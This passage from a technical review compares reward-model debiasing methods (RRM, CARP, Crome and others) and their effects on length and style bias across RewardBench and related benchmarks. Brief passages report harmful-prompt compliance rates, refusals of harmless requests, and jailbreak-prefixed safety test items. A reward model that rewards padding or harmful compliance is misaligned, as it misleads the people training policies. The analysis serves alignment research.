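| DPO, ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| DPO, RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| DPO, RRM without neutral pairs | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

With best-of-64, RRM's choices were 41% shorter and still won more often, even without the adjustment for length. Moving from 8 candidates to 64 raised RRM's length-controlled win rate from 47.7% to 62.8%, while the average response length stayed at 1,770 characters, so the extra selection apparently favored something other than length. Best-of-N is also the harder test for RRM, because the candidates all respond to the same prompt and the added training pairs never compare two such responses.

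ODIN, the two-headed reward model that penalizes correlation with length, produced the shortest responses. It did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench and worse on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two corrections, because ODIN scores each response separately and RRM compares responses in pairs.

Neutral pairs directly train the reward model to ignore artifacts, yet leaving them out changed the average length by only one character and slightly improved the MT-Bench score. The relevance pairs must therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in length. This fits the idea that the filter matters most, since a filtered relevance pair can train the model to prefer the shorter response, which neutral pairs can't do because they are labeled as ties.

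Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses. They trained RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data, then put the same phrase in front of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the candidates for best-of-N. A reward model that ignored the phrase would pick responses with it about as often as they appeared among the candidates. RRM came closer to this than the ordinary model did, with both 8 and 64 candidates. The outcome was the same in a second test, where they added bold type and an emoji to the training data and the emoji to candidates. They published both results only as plots.

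This is better evidence than the proof. In the original pairs, both responses are on topic and the phrase always marks the chosen one, so a model could easily have learned to rely on the phrase there and not elsewhere. RRM seems to have done this less than it could have. But it was only more robust than the ordinary model, which is a weaker result than having no causal arrow from artifact to label.

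### Re-runs by other groups

Two later papers used RRM as a baseline for their own methods. Srivastava and colleagues trained it on only the UltraFeedback dataset, using three base models, each as both a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model. Lu and colleagues trained only Bradley-Terry models, on a random tenth of the original 700,000 pairs. The table shows how many percentage points RRM gained or lost on RewardBench, relative to an ordinary reward model from the same study.

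| Study | Model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 9B, pairwise | +3.5 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| | Gemma 2B, pairwise | +1.2 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 9B, pairwise | +1.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| | Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | +4.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| | Qwen 7B, pairwise | +3.9 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
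| | Qwen 7B, Bradley-Terry | +5.5 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| | Gemma 2B, pairwise | +12.5 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| | Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | +1.4 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | +1.3 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| | Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | 0.0 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |

The 9B pairwise model, the closest match to the original experiment, gained 1.3 points instead of 3.5. Four of Srivastava and colleagues' other five runs gained more than the original. The 12.5-point gain is weak evidence of a benefit, because the ordinary model in that run scored only 46.7% on Reasoning, worse than guessing.

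Chat Hard improved every time. The drop in Reasoning recurred in only one of the eight re-runs, so it was probably not a general effect of the method, and Liu and colleagues' explanation for it may be unnecessary.

The main concern is safety, where Liu and colleagues warn in an appendix that their labels could do harm. A neutral pair may label a safe response and a dangerous one as a tie. A relevance pair may reward dangerous instructions for being on topic, even though labelers originally rejected them. Stock refusals also fit this scheme poorly because they contain almost nothing specific to the prompt. Liu and colleagues propose removing pairs whose winner scores low on a separate safety model, or having a language model check the labels against written rules.

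Those problems could explain the large losses in Lu and colleagues' runs, but so could the way they adapted the method. A Bradley-Terry model has no standard way to learn from ties, so they penalized the squared difference between the two rewards. Srivastava and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models with RRM, and the 9B version gained 3.8 points on Safety.

RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure whether a model still uses artifacts. Srivastava and colleagues also tested RRM on reWordBench, which alters benchmark examples in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In one comparison using the 9B pairwise model, the ordinary reward model scored 60.0% and RRM scored 64.7%. Both had scored above 80% on the unaltered benchmark, so RRM retained most of the sensitivity to such changes.

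### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues' own method, CARP (April 2026), tries to measure relevance directly. It trains a small model, called a decoder, to reconstruct the prompt from the response, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the response strays from what the user asked. For example, instructions for repotting a cactus make the user's question easy to guess, and adding compliments or filler doesn't make it any easier.

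The decoder works with the internal numbers of a language model, Llama-3-8B, instead of text. A sparse autoencoder first turns each response into a long list of features and sets all but the 192 strongest to zero. The decoder is a linear map from this list to the list of numbers that represents the prompt. If $u$ is the response's list, $x$ the prompt's, and $\hat L$ and $\hat b$ the decoder's learned weights, the reconstruction error is

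$$s = \|\hat L u + \hat b - x\|^2$$

Lu and colleagues call this the Semantic Alignment Score, although a lower score means better alignment. They trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different large models. The four responses to a prompt reflect the same intention but differ in style, so training on all of them should make the decoder rely on what they have in common.

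Two theorems formalize this. With enough data, the decoder comes close to an ideal one that uses only the intention, if artifacts are independent of the prompt and average out across responses. These assumptions are doubtful for length. If the four responses to an essay prompt are all long, length doesn't average out, and the decoder can use it to infer that the prompt asked for an essay. The bound for a new response also includes a term that grows with the variability of artifacts and doesn't shrink with more training data.

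To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 chosen responses, making half of them longer and half more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When the decoder was trained on only one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%. Quadrupling the number of prompts raised that only to 83.3%, so training on several responses per prompt helped.

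This result supports CARP as a detector of padding, but not the claim that the error is independent of artifacts. If the error didn't depend on style, the original and the rewrite would each rank higher about half the time. Even if the decoder ranked the original above every flattering rewrite, it must still have ranked the original above about three quarters of the longer ones. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between error and length (0.01) across ordinary responses. The two findings are compatible because a naturally long response may contain more about the topic, while a padded one doesn't.

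The decoder's error distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones with 48.7% accuracy, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it means the error adds information that the labels lack. But it also means that the error alone doesn't predict which response people prefer.

### Adding the reconstruction error to the loss

CARP changes the Bradley-Terry loss for a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $d$ to

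$$-\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_d + k\,(s_c - s_d)\big)$$

If the chosen response reconstructs the prompt better and $k(s_c - s_d) = -1$, its reward must exceed the other response's by one more point to reach the same loss, so training pushes harder to widen that gap. If the chosen response reconstructs the prompt worse and the term is +1, training pushes less. The rationale is that labelers who prefer the less relevant response may have been responding to an artifact.

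Lu and colleagues prove that the best reward under this loss equals the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. If a trained model matched that formula, CARP would keep any length bonus in the ordinary reward and only add a relevance term.

However, the formula doesn't seem to describe the models they trained. For the 9B model they set $k$ to 64,000. In one of their examples, adding compliments to an answer about tacos raises the error from 0.7713 to 0.7767. Multiplied by 64,000, that change becomes 346 points, when a lead of 5 points already implies near certainty. A reward dominated by this term would predict preferences about as well as the error itself does, which is no better than guessing, but the trained model is right 87% of the time.

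More likely, such a large $k$ turns the loss into a switch. If the chosen response reconstructs the prompt even slightly better than the rejected one, the pair influences the model at full strength, however well the model already predicts it. If the chosen response does slightly worse, the pair has almost no influence. The term applies only after the first of two passes through the data, so CARP would amount to ordinary training followed by a second pass on a selected subset. This is again an inference, and it assumes that the published errors are on the same scale as those in the loss. If it is right, much of the effect of both CARP and RRM comes from choosing which pairs to train on.

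The table compares the three kinds of reward model on RewardBench. The last column counts every test pair equally.

| | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, ordinary | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| 9B, RRM | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| 9B, CARP | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |
| 2B, ordinary | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| 2B, RRM | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
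| 2B, CARP | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

CARP did better than RRM at the larger size and worse at the smaller one. The comparison somewhat favors CARP because Lu and colleagues chose CARP's $k$ by RewardBench accuracy but ran RRM with the settings from the original paper.

In best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval 2, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and cut the average response from 1,667 characters to 1,611. These changes are much smaller than RRM's, although the ordinary model here already selected much shorter responses than Liu and colleagues' did.

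A test with rewritten responses gave a clearer result. Lu and colleagues made a longer version of each chosen response, a shortened version of that, and another long version that drifted off topic. Between the long and short versions, the ordinary 9B model scored 24.6% and CARP 48.0%, where 50% would mean no consistent preference. The paper describes this as a reduction in length bias but doesn't define which version counts as correct, so the ordinary model may have favored either one. Between the on-topic and off-topic versions, the ordinary model was right 50.0% of the time and CARP 64.2%. CARP was evidently more sensitive to topic, but it still scored the off-topic response higher in more than a third of cases.

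### Refusals and wrong answers

Refusals are a problem for any method that rewards relevance. When a user asks how to make a weapon, the prompt is far easier to reconstruct from detailed instructions than from "I can't help with that." The reward model would then learn less from the labeler's preference for the refusal, because the modified loss would discount it as a likely mistake.

Lu and colleagues' solution is to drop the extra term and use the ordinary loss for any pair in which the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a cutoff of 0.005. For the 2B model, Safety accuracy was 83.2% with the ordinary reward model and 79.1% with this cutoff. It fell to 65.7% when they raised the cutoff to 1.0, which should almost completely disable it, so the cutoff recovers most of the lost accuracy but not all of it. A larger $k$ makes the conflict worse. Increasing it from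 4,000 to 64,000 for the 2B model raised Chat Hard accuracy from 54.8% to 62.7% but lowered Safety accuracy from 81.6% to 77.4%.

The cutoff can't distinguish a good refusal from a bad one because it depends only on the size of the difference in error. A harmless question would also trigger it if the labeler preferred a vague, off-topic response.

Relevance is also weak evidence of truth. The question can be inferred from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as easily as from the correct answer, and in RRM's relevance pairs both would be preferred to an accurate paragraph on an unrelated topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favor responses that are on topic but wrong, and rely on human labels to teach the model which answers are correct.

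## Training on responses rewritten to change one attribute

RRM's added pairs never contain two responses that both address the prompt, so they can't teach a reward model to prefer a true answer to a false one on the same topic. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds such pairs by having a language model rewrite existing responses. For example, the model makes a response less accurate while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. Each rewrite approximates a counterfactual, which here is the response we would have seen if its accuracy alone had been different.

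### How Crome builds its pairs

Crome relies on an "oracle", a capable language model that supplies both the attributes and the rewrites. The main experiments use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

1. The oracle reads a prompt with its two responses and lists five attributes that should determine quality.
2. For each attribute, it makes the chosen response worse and the rejected response better.
3. Each rewrite forms a pair with the response it came from. The original chosen response beats its worsened version, and the improved version of the rejected response beats the original.
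4. Original and rewritten pairs also appear under an unrelated prompt, labeled as ties. These are neutral pairs like RRM's.
5. RRM's filter keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Each original pair yields ten rewritten pairs, one for each of five attributes in each of its two responses, and about as many neutral pairs. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size.

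Each rewritten pair consists of a response and its own rewrite, so its label doesn't depend on the original labeler. In the hypothetical dataset 2, labelers wrongly chose the longer response in 100 of 1,000 pairs, so the oracle would sometimes worsen the weaker response and improve the stronger one. The new labels would still be correct if the rewrites worked as intended. The 100 mistakes would remain in the data, but alongside up to 10,000 comparisons decided by content.

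The training loss has one part for preferences and one for ties:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{original, rewritten}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{neutral}} \big[\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big]$$

The first part is the usual preference loss. The second is smallest when the two rewards are equal. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the loss on a neutral pair is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.13 when they are two points apart. The published formula has the opposite sign on the second part, which is probably a misprint, because it would train the model to widen the reward gap between tied responses.

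### One prompt and its rewrites

In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and notes that other causes exist. The rejected response leaves out both points and refers to a "Table 1" that isn't there. The oracle lists five attributes with importance scores: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

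| Rewrite | What changes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, less accurate | Greenhouse gases now make the sky brighter, and warming has one major cause | Similar |
| Chosen, less clear | The explanations of how each cause warms the planet disappear | Shorter |
| Chosen, worse format | The same text appears without a table | Similar |
| Chosen, less concise | Chatty phrases come before the table | Longer |
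| Rejected, more accurate | The response explains how the gases trap heat | Longer |
| Rejected, more concise | The descriptions lose some words | Shorter |

The rewrites don't isolate attributes very well. The "less clear" version is also less complete, because the oracle removed explanations instead of making them harder to follow.

It is also surprising to see format and conciseness listed as causal attributes, since the paper's main examples of spurious attributes are formatting and length. Format belongs in the list here because the user asked for a table. Including conciseness means that a model trained on these pairs learns to penalize padding, which is different from ignoring length. Srivastava and colleagues emphasize that nobody has to specify the spurious features in advance. This is true of the developer, but on this prompt the oracle named two of them in its list of causal attributes.

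The rewrites could strengthen the association between length and the label. Suppose improving accuracy, completeness or clarity always adds words, improving conciseness always removes them, and improving format doesn't change the length. The longer response then wins six of the eight rewritten pairs that differ in length, or 75%, compared with 60% in dataset 2. The filter may offset this, because an ordinary model that favors length will get most of those six pairs right and the conciseness pairs wrong. The final balance depends on which attributes the oracle lists and on the first model's errors, as it did with RRM.

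### Accuracy on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. The table shows results for the pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% |
| Chat Hard | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
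| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| reWordBench | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |

Almost all of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from Safety and Reasoning. RRM was weak on Safety because its training labels can favor dangerous instructions for being on topic. Crome avoids that problem because it compares each response with a rewritten version of the same response.

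Crome's advantage is less consistent on Chat Hard. The Bradley-Terry version of the 9B model scored 65.8% there, below RRM's 69.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, Crome was behind RRM by 3.1 points in the pairwise version and 1.0 in the Bradley-Terry version, but it was ahead with Gemma-2-2B.

Results on RewardBench 2 were similarly mixed. Crome scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the ordinary model, because it beat RRM by more than 9 points in both factuality and safety. But it scored lower than even the ordinary model on math (61.8% against 63.9%) and on following precise instructions (31.9% against 33.8%). It is unclear why the math score fell when the Reasoning score on the older benchmark improved so much.

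On reWordBench, the benchmark of altered examples, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit, by an average of 9.1 points in the published comparison. Four of the 23 edits put a jailbreak prompt before a safety question, and these four account for about 62% of the average gain. On paraphrasing, which is closer to a change of style, Crome gained 5.6 points over RRM. It did 31 points worse than RRM when the edit appended the losing piece of code to the winning one.

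A model can also score higher on altered examples because it is better at the unaltered ones. Srivastava and colleagues calculated the percentage of its accuracy that each model lost when the examples were altered. The ordinary model lost 21.8%, RRM 21.5% and Crome 19.8%. So Crome is considerably more accurate at judging responses, but only slightly less sensitive to superficial edits.

### Choosing responses and training policies

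In the best-of-N test, each reward model picked one of N responses that Gemma-2-9B wrote to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 candidates, Crome's pick beat RRM's in 28% of cases, lost in 14% and tied in the rest. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, Crome's pick won about two thirds of the time with both set sizes, so the larger set mainly gave the two models more chances to pick different responses.

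The benefit was smaller in a test with harmful prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts for which the selected response complied with the request.

| Candidates | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome had the lowest rate of harmful responses throughout, but the rate rose with the number of candidates for all three models. With 32 candidates, refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 6% for each model.

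The evidence on length is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues collected the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. On these 1,105 pairs, accuracy was 65.3% for the ordinary model, 68.6% for RRM and 83.1% for Crome. When the gap was at least 100 tokens, Crome's accuracy was still 83.2%, while the ordinary model's fell to 63.5%.

A model that always picked the shorter response would score 100% on this test, so the result alone doesn't show that Crome ignores length. But such a model would do badly on the rest of RewardBench, and Crome's overall average of 87.8% is a little higher than its score on these pairs, so it probably hasn't learned to favor short responses instead. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures weight the categories differently.

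Policies trained with Crome still wrote long responses. Srivastava and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, in which each reward model chose the best and worst of four responses, and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
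| Crome | 78.5% | 59.9% | 3,445 |

The policy trained with Crome has the best length-controlled win rate, but its responses are only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Adjusting for length lowers its win rate by 18.6 points. ODIN, which penalizes correlation with length directly, produced responses about half as long and won far less often. Some of the length in Crome's responses may be useful content, but a reward model that had stopped rewarding padding would probably have changed the average length by more than 4%. RRM made responses longer here, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.

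### Which ties help

Like RRM's neutral pairs, ties under an unrelated prompt can't stop a model from rewarding length in on-topic responses. Srivastava and colleagues write that if a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to do so only when the content is relevant to the prompt.

They also tried two kinds of tie between on-topic responses. For a paraphrase tie, the oracle rewords a response without changing its meaning. For a matched tie, it rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen one's content but keeps the rejected response's style. The matched tie comes closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance, because content is supposed to stay fixed while length, formatting and tone differ.

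The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points. All the versions include the rewritten pairs.

| Ties added | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
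| Unrelated and matched | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

The gains in Safety and Reasoning appear without ties, so they come from the rewritten pairs. Adding ties under an unrelated prompt mainly improves the Chat Hard score, where a model trained on the rewritten pairs alone is 7 points below RRM.

These results don't support Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that every kind of tie improves on having none. Paraphrase and matched ties are slightly worse than none on RewardBench. Ties under an unrelated prompt, the kind Crome uses, are worse than none on reWordBench, which is meant to measure robustness. Matched ties did best on reWordBench, as we would expect if comparing on-topic responses is what teaches a model to ignore style. Their lower score on Chat Hard may reflect imperfect rewrites, since labeling two responses as tied when one is better teaches the model to ignore a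 difference in quality.

### Rewriting the style itself

Srivastava and colleagues avoid editing style directly because an edit can accidentally change the content and nobody can list every stylistic feature a model might exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does edit style directly to study particular biases in preference models, including preferences for jargon and vagueness. It instructs a language model to change one of these features in a response.

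For vagueness, one instruction is to write a version that sounds comprehensive by touching on many aspects of the topic without much detail. A second is to reverse this by covering the aspect most relevant to the question in more depth, at about the same length as the vague version. If the lengths weren't matched, a broad overview could be preferred simply because it was longer.

The two versions still differ in content, since one covers several points thinly and the other covers one point well. A reader who asked for an overview could reasonably prefer the vaguer one, so these pairs shouldn't all be labeled ties. Jargon is closer to pure style. The instruction for removing it is to replace technical terms with words a non-expert would understand, which should leave most of the meaning intact. But a specialist may need the precise term, so the right label again depends on the reader. Counterfactual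 pairs can show how a preference model's scores change with style, but people need to judge the same pairs to determine whether those changes are wrong.

### What the recovery theorem leaves open

The 2025 preprint of Crome includes a theorem about when rewritten pairs reveal the true reward. It gives every response $k$ causal and $\ell$ spurious attributes, each either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of the causal attributes and of products of two of them, and most of the weights are zero. A perfect rewriter flips one causal attribute and holds the others fixed. Given $m$ such rewrites, the theorem bounds the error in the estimated weights $\hat\theta$:

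$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k + \ell)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the true weights, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all but the largest. The error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, so thousands of unlisted features would barely increase it.

This depends on the earlier assumption that spurious attributes are never effects of causal ones. Flipping a causal attribute then leaves length unchanged, so the separate length term cancels when we compare a response with its rewrite. The rewritten pairs therefore contain no information about that term's weight. The theorem's estimator sets the weight to zero because it picks the weights with the smallest total size among those that fit the data. Crome's training loss doesn't favor small weights in this way, and it is also computed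 on the original preference pairs, in which length may well predict the label.

If length does change with the causal attributes, training on these rewrites can teach the reward model to reward length itself. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of length changing with clarity. Suppose greater accuracy is worth 2 points and adds 50 words, while greater clarity is worth 1 point and adds 100 words. A reward model that gives 1.5 points for accuracy, nothing for clarity and 1 point per 100 words fits both kinds of rewrite exactly, but it also gives a point for 100 words of padding.

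Adding conciseness to the list would expose this reward, because the oracle would produce padded versions labeled as worse. Rewrites of the same attribute that add different numbers of words would also help. But adding conciseness requires naming the feature to correct, which Crome was supposed to make unnecessary.

The bound is also too loose to be informative about the experiments. The proof uses $c = 4\sqrt{2}$ and sets aside fewer than $k/80$ of the largest weights, so with five attributes it sets aside none. The right-hand side is then at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Guessing zero for every weight would give an error smaller than this bound.

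Srivastava and colleagues dropped the theorem from the version published at ICLR 2026 and list formal guarantees as future work. They also describe Crome as "inspired by" a causal model, whereas the preprint used "grounded in".

### How much the oracle contributes

Crome's reward model learns from Gemini's knowledge as well as from the causal design of the rewrites. For example, when Gemini turns a correct account of the greenhouse effect into a wrong one, the reward model learns some climate science. Crome may therefore outperform RRM because it isolates causes, or because it learned from a larger model that RRM didn't use.

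Replacing Gemini with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B, helps show how much this matters. The table also includes each oracle's accuracy when it judged the RewardBench pairs directly.

| | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 82.5% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 64.7% |
| Crome with Gemma oracle | 85.2% | 68.8% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| Crome with Gemini oracle | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 73.1% |
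| Gemma oracle alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 86.1% | 85.5% | – |
| Gemini oracle alone | 85.0% | 69.1% | 86.3% | 90.9% | – |

With Gemma-3-27B as the weaker oracle, Crome's lead over RRM shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome also falls behind RRM on Chat Hard. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal framework produces the improvement. But even the weaker oracle is three times the size of the 9B reward model, so it could also have supplied knowledge that RRM lacked.

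Srivastava and colleagues' better argument is that each reward model beat its own oracle, by 2.9 points with Gemini and 2.2 with Gemma. A model that only copied its teacher's judgments shouldn't do that. However, rewriting is easier for the oracle than judging, because it can make a correct solution wrong by introducing an error, without having to find one in two unfamiliar solutions. The reward model can therefore learn from better labels than the oracle would give as a judge, but those labels still depend on the oracle's knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues themselves describe the method as eliciting the oracle's "latent knowledge". They also tested the oracles without attribute lists or special prompting, which might have raised the oracles' scores.

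An appendix to the Crome paper reports a control with matched budgets. Gemini's rewrites cost an estimated $120, compared with $300 to train RRM, so the control gave RRM 25% or 50% more preference data to compensate. RRM's average stayed between 82.5% and 82.8%, while Crome reached 86.0% even with a third less data. This rules out more data as the reason Crome did better, but the extra data were standard preference pairs, so RRM still had no help from Gemini.

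Another control used the same oracle but had it rewrite responses along five features that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The resulting model was 4.6 points less accurate than Crome on RewardBench. The choice of attributes clearly matters, but this control is easy to beat, since training a model to score responses partly on emoji should make it worse.

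The experiments lack a control that would separate the two explanations. Gemini could write the same number of generally better or worse responses without being told to change only one attribute. If a model trained on those pairs matched Crome, isolating attributes would have added little. Without that comparison, the results support training on a strong model's rewrites more firmly than the causal argument for doing so.

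Crome's advantage also shrinks with better preference data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts from the Skywork dataset, Crome averaged 90.4% on RewardBench, only 1.8 points above RRM's 88.6%, while the ordinary model averaged 85.4%. The smaller lead is consistent with the oracle filling gaps in the original data, although higher scores also leave less room for improvement.

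### Equalizing rewards across two versions of a prompt

Crome changes how the reward model learns, whereas Demir and colleagues leave a biased reward model unchanged and correct for the bias while training the policy. Their counterfactuals are about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. They labeled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer, as it should for a question about a sex-specific disease but not for one about résumé formatting.

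The reward model, from the Skywork series, gave identical responses higher rewards when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO standardizes rewards within each prompt, which cancels a bonus that every response to the prompt receives but not differences in reward among those responses. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for the other, the policy will learn to answer the two groups differently.

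The simplest of their reward-matching methods adds a penalty on the gap between the average rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ under the two prompts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

In practice, this becomes a correction to each response's reward. Suppose the average reward is 5 for responses to the first prompt and 3 for responses to the second, and the correction has a weight of 0.1, as in the experiments. A response one point above its prompt's average loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 points under the first prompt and gains 0.2 under the second. The policy therefore learns more slowly from above-average responses when the prompt's average is high, and faster when it is low.

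The penalty shrinks whether the policy does better for one group or worse for the other. If rewards under each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the gap exceeds 10 points, the correction outweighs the original reward, and GRPO would push the policy toward worse responses to the favored prompt. Gaps that large may never occur, but the objective alone doesn't prevent this.

The final version, described earlier, uses fixed rules to swap words such as "she" and "he". It then compares both sets of responses under one prompt and again under the other.

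Demir and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on conversations that never mention people. Three language models judged whether the advice, tone and assumed abilities stayed the same across each pair of prompts, and whether the response commented on demographics unnecessarily. Ordinary GRPO made the policy more helpful but lowered all four scores. The version that compares rewards under the same prompt scored highest, and its reward on unrelated prompts rose by about the same amount.

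Other versions failed. Averaging a response's reward under the two prompts led the policy to add paragraphs of demographic commentary, perhaps because the reward model scored them highly under both. Making the policy's next-word probabilities agree under the two prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but the policy's longer answers still diverged.

With every method, the policy became less even-handed during reinforcement learning. Even with the best method, the reward model preferred responses written for a prompt's own group by 0.41 to 0.97 points. Demir and colleagues say their methods slow the growth of the bias, and they leave reward models that ignore demographic cues to future work.

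This approach would be harder to apply to length. Fixed rules can swap "she" and "he" without affecting the advice, but they can't expand a 100-word answer to 300 words and keep the same content. A language model would have to rewrite each response during training, and as with Crome's rewrites, it could change the content too.

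## Testing whether a reward model still uses the shortcut

Studies of these methods measure success in different ways, and a reward model can do well on one measure while still rewarding padding. A convincing test has to show that the reward stays the same when only the length changes and that it changes when the content does. The second condition is necessary because a reward model that gives every response the same score would meet the first.

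The size of a length effect means little without a content effect to compare it with. Suppose 100 words of padding add 0.2 points to the reward and correcting a factual error adds 0.4. A wrong answer with 200 words of padding then ties with a correct answer that has none. If we divide all rewards by ten, the padding effect shrinks to 0.02 per 100 words, but the two answers still tie. A policy trained on the smaller rewards would be just as biased if the developer also divided the KL weight $\beta$ by ten.

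### Benchmarks that favor a style

Most papers report accuracy on a benchmark of right and wrong responses. If the right responses also share a style, a reward model can score well by rewarding that style. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case in the math pairs of RewardBench, where every correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one gives it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could get every pair right by detecting the box alone. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

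*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by comparing right and wrong answers in every combination of its three styles. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing the stronger author. The table shows three of the nearly 40 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, and a hypothetical rule that always picks the more elaborate style and guesses when the styles match.

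| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Always the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The Skywork model and SOLAR have opposite style biases that their averages don't show. Skywork has the best average but does worse than chance when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Its accuracy on Hard comparisons in math is only 28.4%. SOLAR does best when the right answer is plain.

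The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy reflects content as well as style. In the chat domain, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones 351, so the detailed ones almost certainly contain more information. A reward model can reasonably score them higher, and is wrong only when it lets the extra detail outweigh a factual error. A preference for length lowers Normal accuracy too, because detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens, 55 more than detailed correct ones.

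*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a reward model can get by guessing. In five of its six domains, the model has to pick the one right response out of four, so chance is 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, comes closer to testing both conditions at once. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This detects arbitrary preferences between "red" and "green", but it doesn't compare a short answer with a padded version of the same answer.

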